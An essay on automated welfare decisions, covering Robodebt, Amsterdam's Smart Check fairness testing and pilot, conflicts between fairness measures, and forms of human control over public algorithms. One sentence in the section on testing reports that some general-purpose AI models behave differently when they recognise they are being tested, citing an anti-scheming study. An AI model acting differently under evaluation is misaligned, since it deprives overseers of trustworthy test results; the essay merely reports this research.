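Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, produced false debts even when its data were correct. The welfare department compared the fortnightly income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

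Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work and spends the other six months unemployed on benefits. She correctly reports no earnings while unemployed. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars for each, so she appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars each time she claimed, and the department demands repayment. The tax record is accurate, and a newer one would give the same result.

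The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme had no proper legal basis. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that the law did not allow debts calculated this way. Robodebt's fault was therefore in its design from the start, like the double-counted rent in the earlier example. The scheme also removed a check by staff, who had previously investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old.

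### Which repair would have helped

The three cases differ in how much better records, a different rule or an earlier staff check would have helped:

| | Complete and current records | A different rule | A staff check before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit | People who came home by ferry, by train or over the land border would not have looked absent | With a month's notice, claimants could have replied before losing money | The simplified PAYE check alone would have spared 5,327 people a suspension |
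| South African grant | Former students and workers would not have lost the grant because of old entries | Counting only regular income would have left out loans and other people's money | Staff could have asked what an entry or a deposit meant |
| Robodebt | Newer annual totals would have made little difference | Using actual fortnightly earnings would have avoided the false debts | Payslips would have shown when the person had worked |

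South Africa provides the clearest evidence on old data, because even the government accepted that its databases were out of date. The British records were mainly incomplete, although the five-year window also added old absences. The published figures don't show how many people HMRC investigated because of that window.

Child Benefit is the best evidence on missing staff checks because HMRC ran nearly the same scheme first with an early PAYE check and then without one. But the check would not have helped the 8,829 other eligible claimants in the rollout, some of whom may have been self-employed or out of work. For them, the rule on immediate suspension mattered more. The check also worked partly because it gave staff a second source of information, so the case does not show whether officials catch errors when they see only the system's output.

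HMRC could restore the 5,327 payments within weeks because it already had the payroll records that cleared those claimants. The agency in the invented example had no records that would have cleared its couriers.

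## Why ethical checks before release miss later harm

Before the rollout, nobody at HMRC formally assessed the risk of moving the PAYE check. Amsterdam's welfare department, by contrast, spent years testing a model called Smart Check for unfairness before using it on real applicants. The model picked out benefit applications that seemed worth investigating. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a summary by Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that obtained the model, concludes that the city followed every piece of advice in the "Responsible AI playbook". In live use, Smart Check still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and these were the opposite of the groups it had wrongly flagged more often in the city's first test.

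### What each check can find

In a bias test, developers run a model on cases with known answers and compare its errors between groups, such as men and women. The test can reveal unequal treatment that nobody intended, but it covers only the groups the developers compare and the cases they have answers for.

An impact assessment is a written review of what a system is for, what data it uses, whom it could harm and how staff will limit the harm. It can uncover an unlawful use of data before anyone runs the model, and the law sometimes requires one. But like the risk scores in the British government's toolkit, it covers only harms that somebody has thought of.

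Consultation brings in the people the system will affect. They can object to its purpose, which evaluators take for granted when they compare error rates, but they can't tell from a presentation how often the model will be wrong.

Developers can also choose a model that people can inspect. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate curve for each fact about an applicant and adds up the results, so an analyst can see how much someone's assets contribute to the score. Analysts can spot an absurd pattern in these curves, but they can't tell from them how long a sensible pattern will last. In the invented benefit-review model, the effect of irregular earnings would have looked reasonable until the couriers switched to daily pay.

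Amsterdam used all of these. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, is titled *Researchworthiness* and mentions separate assessments of data protection, human rights and the use of AI. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review investigation, reports that the city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

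In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, called on the city to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued, but removed age and some other variables in response.

### From past investigations to a risk score

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, but not sex, nationality or ethnic background. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, so a wrong flag could do harm even if the city eventually paid the benefit.

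The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the training files were labeled "investigation worthy". The city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

Even the 7% overstates how many flags were right. A city adviser said that more than half of investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, which would leave less than 3.5% with a real problem, plus an unknown number that caseworkers missed. The training files therefore had a far higher base rate than the applications the model would score, so there was at least label shift. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

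Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers for bias as well. It found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

In May 2022, city analysts ran the first version of the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model's errors were skewed in the opposite direction from the caseworkers'. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

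The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) says models often become biased by using sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check shows that leaving out nationality is not enough to prevent bias, presumably because some of the 15 facts it used were correlated with nationality.

### Principles leave the choice of measure open

The supporters and critics of Smart Check all agreed that the city should treat applicants fairly. Brent Mittelstadt argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that such broad agreement can hide real disagreement about what a principle requires. Many published AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, but doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health, have long experience of turning principles into decisions, and answer to courts and professional bodies. AI developers mostly lack this shared aim, experience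 and accountability, so a principle such as fairness gives them little guidance on a particular design.

Amsterdam had to define "fair" before it could test anything. It chose to compare the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, reasoning that an unjustified investigation is a burden that different groups should bear equally. It rejected comparing the share of flags that were wrong in each group, because it thought that measure had more to do with efficiency. Someone equally committed to fairness could reply that a flag should be just as likely to be correct for one group as for another.

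Mittelstadt objects to relying on principles alone, and the commitment to fairness did have consequences in Amsterdam. The developers knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. A vague principle can be useful if someone is prepared to stop a project for violating it, even though people still disagree about borderline cases.

Many public bodies may not carry out ethical checks before release. *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article on Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch municipalities, reports that the national guidance on algorithms is often unknown and too complex.

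### Why fairness measures conflict

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of Smart Check:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

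Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong.

The measures disagree because the two groups had different base rates, meaning different shares of applications labelled worth investigating. The table doesn't list the base rates, but they can be derived from it. The second and third rows count the same wrongly flagged people, first as a share of the whole group and then as a share of those not worth investigating. Dividing one by the other gives the share not worth investigating:

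1 − base rate = (wrongly flagged share of the group) / (false positive rate)

The share of non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating is 17.68 / 43.88, or 0.40, so their base rate is about 60%. For Dutch applicants the share is 13.70 / 25.86, or 0.53, so the base rate is about 47%. The model rightly flagged 35.36% of all non-Dutch applicants (53.04 minus 17.68), which is a recall of 59% of those worth investigating. For Dutch applicants, recall was 44%.

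Such high base rates suggest that the figures come from the training and test files, since few ordinary applications are worth investigating. But the second row also matches the 30% difference that Lighthouse Reports gives for the test on recent applications, so the source of the figures is uncertain.

To see why unequal base rates cause a conflict, take the precision formula from the first section and solve it for the false positive rate. With base rate *p*, recall *r*, precision *v* and false positive rate *f*,

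f = r × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v]

If the developers gave both groups the same recall and precision, the only part of the formula that would still differ is p / (1 − p), which is 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would then have to be 1.67 times as high as the rate for Dutch applicants. With a recall of 50% and a precision of 64%, for instance, the rates would be 42% for non-Dutch applicants and 25% for Dutch ones.

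Equalising recall and the false positive rate instead would make precision unequal. If the model caught 50% of the applications worth investigating in each group and wrongly flagged 33% of the others, its flags would be right 69% of the time for non-Dutch applicants and 57% of the time for Dutch ones. It would also flag the two groups at different rates unless its recall equalled its false positive rate, which would make it no better than picking applications at random.

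Alexandra Chouldechova derived this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). She showed that if two groups have different base rates, a yes-or-no classifier with equal precision in both cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal recall. The conflict would disappear if every flag were right, because the false positive rate would then be zero in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, meaning that they match actual rates; positive cases have the same average score in both groups; and negative cases do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. They also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires something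 close to one of those two situations, so allowing small differences doesn't avoid the problem.

Two measures that both count false positives can still conflict. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, the result would have been fair by its chosen measure, but the false positive rate would still have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. An honest non-Dutch applicant would have been more likely to face an investigation than an honest Dutch one. The city's measure would not show this difference because it divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating.

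The proofs rule out equality on all the measures at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing the gap in false positive rates will invariably widen the gap on another measure, which the proofs don't show. A model that does badly on one group because the group's records are poor might improve on several measures if the records got better.

Bias tests are still useful when their measures conflict. A city that mainly worries about needless investigations has a reason to prioritise false positives, and it can publish the other figures so that people can see the trade-off. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. If past investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between 60% and 47% reflects the investigators' judgement. The bias test can't measure how much, because it relies on labels from those investigators.

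### Correcting one bias and moving others

The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which changes how much each past file counts. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula for a file with a given group and label:

weight = (share of files expected if group and label were unrelated) / (actual share of files)

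Suppose 400 of 1,000 training files belong to group A and 600 belong to group B. In group A, 240 files are labelled "worth investigating", and in group B, 270 are. Overall, 51% of the files have this label. If the label were unrelated to group, 204 of group A's files would have it, so each of the 240 gets a weight of 204 / 240, or 0.85. Group A's other files get a weight of 1.23. In group B, the files labelled "worth investigating" get 1.13 and the rest get 0.89. After weighting, the labelled share is 51% in each group, although no label has changed.

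Amsterdam's weights worked in the same direction. Among files worth investigating, the city gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for the other files. The reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and it appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. In its register entry for the pilot, the city said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

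Reweighting had harmful effects that this comparison left out. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

Ionescu and colleagues found similar transfers of error in 3,000 simulated datasets. They focused on medicine, where the main danger is missing someone who needs care. When a minority group had the higher base rate, reweighting raised the share of its cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of that change came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The harm falls differently in welfare investigations, because an applicant the model misses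 is spared a home visit. Reweighting raises the scores of the group with the lower base rate, so more of its honest members may be investigated.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also pointed out before the pilot that a model can treat migrants and women fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. Suppose it wrongly flags 10 in 100 Dutch men, 20 in 100 Dutch women, 20 in 100 migrant men and 10 in 100 migrant women. Comparing applicants by nationality or by sex gives 15% for each group, even though some applicants are twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged.

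Developers could also test combinations of characteristics, but the groups soon become too small to test reliably. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations. If 1,600 applications were spread evenly among them, each combination would have 50, and a model might wrongly flag only a handful of those.

### A passed test holds only for the data tested

The city ran the reweighted model on live applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's accounts put the start of the pilot in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation, after an enforcement officer checked whether the application warranted one.

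The bias reversed:

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, on applications from 2021–22 | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations than the ordinary process, while the chance that an investigation found something hardly changed. The city had wanted fewer investigations and a higher success rate.

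The city's account is more favourable. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, though it calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more false positives. They may use different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there was nothing to compare it with during the pilot, whereas the Pulitzer Center article says a person also reviewed each application. Lighthouse Reports published its code and aggregate data, which makes its version easier to check, but it relied on the city to run the tests, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

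The two accounts of bias may both be right, since a difference in a small pilot can be due to chance. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a relative difference of 22%. A test with the usual 5% significance level would need about 3,200 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which in total is four times the size of Amsterdam's pilot. A smaller pilot would be enough if the model made more errors, but 1,600 applications were probably too few to settle the question.

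Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for real applications, because so few of them were worth investigating. A low threshold would explain the excess flags, and raising it would have been easy, but it wouldn't explain why the errors moved from one nationality to the other.

Reweighting may have overcorrected. Ionescu and colleagues show that when a simple formula includes group membership, reweighting shifts every score in a group by an amount that depends on the base rates in the training data. If Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed less in 2023 than in the files of past investigations, the same correction would have been too large and could have reversed the bias. This is only a hypothesis. Smart Check didn't use nationality, so any correction had to work through facts related to nationality, and the researchers warn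 that the effect may then differ.

The test may also have been incomplete if staff reinvestigated only the applications that the first model flagged, since the reweighted model would have flagged some others. Perhaps the mix of applicants had changed since the pandemic, or the model was underspecified, meaning that versions with equal test results behaved differently later. The pattern in the pilot also resembles the caseworkers' own. Applications from women and Dutch nationals may more often look suspicious without being wrong, or staff may have judged them differently when deciding which flags were right.

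The best response to this problem is better testing. Amsterdam had already gone beyond the usual test on held-back old files by trying the model on more recent applications without affecting anyone. It could have repeated this trial in early 2023 with the reweighted model and a random sample of unflagged applications. That might have revealed the reversal before anyone was investigated because of it. But it would have taken more staff time, and the result would still have applied only to applications like those in the sample.

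Some general-purpose models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, as Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found for covert rule-breaking in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

### Finding harm before change becomes expensive

If tests on old data can't predict live results, an agency has to learn some things by using the system. David Collingridge described the problem with this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its harms. By the time they know them, the technology is so established that changing it is slow and expensive.

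The Dutch national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles in its childcare benefits system, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The scandal became public in 2019, and the government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam and Leiden also used a "Fraud Scorecard" in welfare administration, first introduced more than 20 years ago, that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The cities could have questioned those factors from the first day, so not knowing the effects doesn't fully explain why such systems last.

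A welfare system becomes hard to change partly because the agency reorganises around it. Staff who knew the old procedure move to other jobs, as HMRC found when it needed experienced people to check payroll records. The agency can also lose the human decisions it would compare the system's results against. If Smart Check did entirely replace screening by caseworkers, as Lighthouse Reports says, the city could no longer see whom caseworkers would have flagged in the same months.

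Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly, rather than giving up on control. A short pilot allows this kind of correction, and Amsterdam was able to return to its old process when its pilot ended. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That is a lot for a model it never fully adopted, but much less than the cost of compensating thousands of families.

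However, a pilot kept small for safety may include too few people to reveal the harm. Paul de Koning, who managed Smart Check's pilot, wanted about another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's pace, a year would have brought the total to at least the 6,400 applications in the example above, so his request made statistical sense. But the extra testing would also have exposed several thousand more people to a model that the city suspected of discriminating.

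Running the model in the background, with caseworkers still making every decision, would have avoided much of that risk. Staff would still have needed to investigate some applications only because the model had flagged them, but without consequences for the applicants, as in the first test. The city would also have regained its comparison, though it would not have learned how staff behave when the model's flags affect decisions.

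The timing of political decisions also matters. Amsterdam's city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. By then officials had worked on it for years and chosen a definition of fairness. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that the council "was being informed" and had no real say. The council could still have stopped the system easily, but it would have been easier to question the system's purpose earlier.

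### Failed checks or a successful pilot

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The council agreed the following April.

There is a strong case that the checks failed. Several professional reviews had approved the model, and the city began the pilot believing it was fairer and more accurate than its staff. According to Lighthouse Reports' figures, it was neither. The Participation Council had objected more than a year before the pilot, and de Zwart thought the problems couldn't be fixed. Both doubted that tests could make the model safe, though neither predicted that it would disadvantage women and Dutch nationals. In November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop, arguing that it hadn't shown enough benefit to justify the inevitable risk of automating unequal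 treatment.

Amnesty International draws the broader conclusion that governments should ban risk-profiling algorithms and stop using them in the meantime, as van Trigt reported in *Amnesty International* (2026). One pilot with an uncertain result can't support a ban on its own, but the objection that profiling is wrong in principle doesn't depend on that result.

A check before release can miss a problem and still be part of a process that catches it early. The May 2022 test found that the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality, before the model had affected anyone. Without that test, the city might have put the model into use. The pilot then gave the city reason to doubt the corrected model within months.

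The second reading seems closer to the truth, with two reservations. The city learned partly by putting wrongly flagged people through real investigations. It also stopped the pilot without finding out what had gone wrong. It stopped because it couldn't show that the model was fair, which is a sensible reason to stop using a system that can send investigators to people's homes.

After Amsterdam stopped the Smart Check pilot, applicants still faced an unfair process. They went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to that process was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

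## The argument for keeping humans in control of public decisions

Several people could overrule Smart Check in different ways. An enforcement officer could decide not to investigate an application the model had flagged. The pilot's manager could review the overall results and ask for more testing. Groot Wassink could end the project, and did. Anyone arguing for human control has to specify which of these powers they mean, because a public body can provide one without the others.

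### Five forms of control

| Form of control | Who has it | What they can change | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding each case | A caseworker | The outcome for one person | Patterns across many cases |
| Reviewing flagged cases | A caseworker | The outcome for people the model picks | Anyone the model doesn't pick |
| Supervising, with power to stop | A manager | The threshold, or whether the system runs | The facts of individual cases |
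| Hearing appeals | A tribunal or appeals officer | A decision that someone challenges | People who don't appeal |
| Deciding whether the system should exist | A minister, council or legislature | The system's purpose and existence | Faults that appear only in use |

These powers can't replace one another. A caseworker who clears couriers one at a time may not learn that hundreds more are in the same queue, and her manager may see the queue grow without knowing why. A power can also exist formally but not in practice. South Africa let rejected applicants appeal, for example, but its appeal panels could not consider new evidence.

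The phrase "human in the loop" obscures these differences. Counsel's *Good decision making* uses it for any algorithmic decision process with human input, which covers both an official who investigates for a day and one who clicks a button. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) uses "human oversight" more narrowly, for human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that governments rely too much on this kind of oversight. He would instead have people control whether a system should exist, by requiring an agency to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human role in it works, and to get public approval before using it.

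### What makes control meaningful

The British department promises "meaningful human input" in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) examine what "meaningful" requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They write mainly about weapons that choose their own targets, but they say their ideas apply equally to automated decisions based on machine learning. They point out that someone in the loop may have no real control, for instance if the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They set out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

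The tracking condition says that the whole decision-making system, including its staff, must respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The paper adapts a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. For a benefit claim, the test would be:

- If the claimant were entitled to the benefit, the process would pay her.
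- If she were not entitled, the process would not pay her.

Both statements must hold in a wide range of circumstances. The paper's example of a failure is a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, much as the skin-lesion network relied on ink marks. The condition doesn't require perfection, so people still have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

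The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one human who helped design or operate the system. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for it because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

Suppose a model recommends whether to pay each claim, and an official signs 200 recommendations a day without reading them. If the model wrongly recommended refusing someone, the official would refuse her whatever her file said, so the official does nothing to help the process track the facts. The process might still meet the tracking condition for a while, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to respond to the reasons of people other than its operator, such as legislators. But once the law changes and the model does not, the process stops tracking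 those reasons too, and the official's signature does not correct this.

Whether the process meets the tracing condition depends on why the official doesn't read the files. If she has time to read them but prefers to finish early, responsibility traces back to her choice. If her manager allows two minutes per file, much of it traces back to the manager. The paper says that a pilot should check before a flight whether the plane's systems will let her do what she ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. By the same reasoning, the official should ask whether she will have time to read the files, though a junior employee may not be free to refuse the work if she won't.

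Staff who approve an AI tool's output without checking it can be hard to detect when the tool is usually right. The department uses a tool that matches the health condition on an application for Employment and Support Allowance, a sickness benefit, to a standard list. According to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*, the first version matched only 35% of conditions correctly, and the current one matches 87%. The department says it trains staff to check the result. An agent who never checked would have been wrong most of the time with the first version, and somebody would probably have noticed, but with the current version she would usually be right.

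A system can meet both conditions and still be unjust, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. The conditions also don't specify whose reasons matter. If the South African government used its bank checks to save money, as the High Court found, the checks responded to some officials' reasons, but not to those the constitution requires.

### The argument and its premises

The case for human control in public services can be set out like this:

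1. Developers cannot foresee some of the changes that make a model go wrong.
2. A fixed model cannot tell that its rule no longer fits.
3. A person can find out facts that the model's inputs leave out.
4. The state owes reasons and a hearing to people who cannot take their claim elsewhere.
5. Someone answerable for a decision must be able to change it.

Therefore, public bodies should keep humans in control of systems that make or shape decisions about people.

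The argument rests partly on the errors models make and partly on duties, such as the duty to give reasons. If models never made mistakes, the premises about unforeseen changes and missing facts would no longer support human control. The duty to give reasons would remain, because a person whose application the state correctly refuses can still ask why. Someone who cares only about errors should therefore give up human control wherever machines make fewer errors than officials. The part of the argument about errors also assumes that officials can catch them, which researchers have tested in experiments.

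### Noticing that a model no longer fits

Agencies can foresee many changes. They know when a new law takes effect, and they can test in advance how a model would perform in a recession. Better planning would reduce the number of surprises, but it probably wouldn't have helped with the couriers, since nobody at the agency had a reason to think about how delivery companies pay. Officials would not have foreseen that change either, but unlike a fixed model, they can respond after it happens.

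A more serious objection is that automated monitoring may detect a failure before any official does. Suppose a reviewer handles 40 flagged claims a month. If precision falls from 30% to 17%, the number of incorrect claims she finds falls from about 12 to about 7, which she could easily attribute to chance. A program that pools the findings on all 1,350 flagged claims would detect a fall from about 405 incorrect claims to about 230, which is far too large to be due to chance.

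Agencies should use such programs, but the program in this example works only because officials have checked the claims and recorded what they found. The claimants' records alone might have shown nothing. Somebody also has to choose what to monitor, and HMRC's measures did not capture the harm to Child Benefit claimants.

Models can't detect their own failures, which is a reason to have people who check cases and supervisors who can stop the system when something looks wrong, but not a reason to have someone approve every output.

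### What officials can find out and how well they judge

An official can ring an employer or ask what a bank deposit was for, which South Africa's automated checks could not do.

But having more information doesn't always lead to better decisions. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence for algorithms in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen which defendants to release. It could have reduced crime, which here largely means failing to return to court, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Unlike the algorithm, the judges saw the defendants in person, but this didn't make them better at predicting.

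Officials can be biased as well as inaccurate, as Amsterdam found when it tested its own caseworkers. Green, who is generally critical of government algorithms, acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants.

The bail study, however, is about forecasting. A bail judge has to guess what a defendant will do, whereas a benefits official often has to establish what has already happened, such as whether a claimant lost her second job in March. The official can find that out by asking. The study is a good reason not to let officials adjust risk scores on a hunch, but it isn't evidence against letting them investigate. Investigations can also be biased, because officials decide whom to believe. An agency should therefore compare its officials' errors between groups of claimants, as it does for a model.

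### Reasons, hearings and their cost

When a benefit agency refuses someone's claim, she can't apply to a competitor, as she could if a bank refused her a loan, and she may have no other income. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece about American benefits, argues that before the state takes something from a person, it owes her a reason, a chance to respond and a human who is obliged to listen. It describes Robert Austin, who applied for food stamps, emergency cash and health cover for his daughter in 2022, while the two were living in his car in Texas. They qualified, but the state's automated system refused them, and he could not reach anyone who could explain why.

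American law recognises a version of this duty. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that the government must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. The Court reasoned that an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on during the dispute.

But hearings and reviews cost money and can delay payments to the people they are meant to protect. If checking a claim takes an hour, the invented agency would need about 70 people to examine all 10,000 claims it receives each month, but only about 10 to examine the 1,350 flagged claims. Some honest claimants are also better off when a model chooses whom to check. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions says that before it used its model for benefit advances, every Universal Credit claimant had to attend an appointment before receiving one.

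Courts also consider cost. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits without a full hearing first. The Court weighed the person's interest against the cost to the government, and considered how likely a mistake was and how much an extra safeguard would help.

An agency can reduce the cost by letting software approve straightforward claims and having officials review those it might refuse. Claimants still face some risk, because a wrong approval can become a debt. CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* notes that the British department recovers overpayments. But if an official examines the case before the agency demands the money back, the claimant has a chance to explain.

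Another objection is that applying the same rule to everyone may be fairer than giving officials discretion. Green describes a dilemma that the political scientist Michael Lipsky identified in front-line public services. Officials must treat everyone equally under the rules but also respond to individual circumstances, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) against a general right to have a human decide one's case, and prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Reuben Binns, by contrast, argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020) that individual justice means judging each case on its own merits, which requires human judgement.

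Huq's position is persuasive when clear rules are applied to good records. Whether someone earning 900 falls below a limit of 1,000 shouldn't depend on which official opens her file. But a uniform rule can treat people unequally if their records differ in quality, as happened to South African applicants who were still on old student lists. It can also be unlawful, as Robodebt's income averaging was.

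Calibration doesn't resolve all of Binns's concerns either. A claimant can't learn from a calibrated score of 30% what is wrong with her claim, or whether anything is. And an agency can't know that the score is still calibrated unless people keep checking recent claims.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

When software rejects a claim, the agency can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame the agency's data. Putting an official's name on the decision may not solve this, because the official may then take the blame for something she couldn't control.

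In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while the operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their control panel indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

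Green thinks policies requiring human oversight can have the same effect, because they let suppliers and agencies shift responsibility onto junior staff. The official who gets two minutes per file is easy to blame. If she approves a fraudulent claim that the model flagged, her manager can ask why she ignored the warning. If she refuses an honest claimant, the agency can say that a human made the decision.

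This is a strong objection to nominal control, but the premise requires that the person who answers for an outcome can change it. An official should answer for what she had the time and information to check, and her manager should answer for the time she was given. Someone senior also has to answer for the whole system, and HMRC had no such person for its Child Benefit scheme.

Agencies may still choose nominal human control because it is cheap. This could do harm by making a bad system look safe enough to adopt, which is Green's main worry. An agency that can't afford real review would do better to admit that its decisions are automated, so that legislators and courts can judge them on that basis.

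### Selecting and deciding in the Universal Credit trial

In 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to help choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review. DWP set up these reviews in 2022 to find and correct errors in claims, according to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* says a review can find that someone receives too little as well as too much.

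The department says in its defence that the model only selects claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes a spokesperson as saying that decisions on these cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff". Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. The department makes the same distinction about its new power to have banks identify accounts that may break benefit rules. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* says that a flag from a bank "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing".

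The main critics, researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, say that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. Jed Meers, one of the researchers, told Polish Express in *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* that most people under review will turn out to have been paid correctly, but will face weeks of stress and the threat of losing income while they prove it. The lab is also concerned that the new model could repeat the biases of earlier tools. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department's own analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in its model for advances.

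Whether selecting is really separate from deciding depends on what happens to claimants before an official reaches a decision. They have 14 days to provide evidence, which can include documents several years old. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Case Reviews*, pointed out before the trial that the department could refer someone on suspicion of fraud just for not responding. A claimant who missed the request because she was in hospital could therefore come under suspicion before anyone had found a mistake in her claim.

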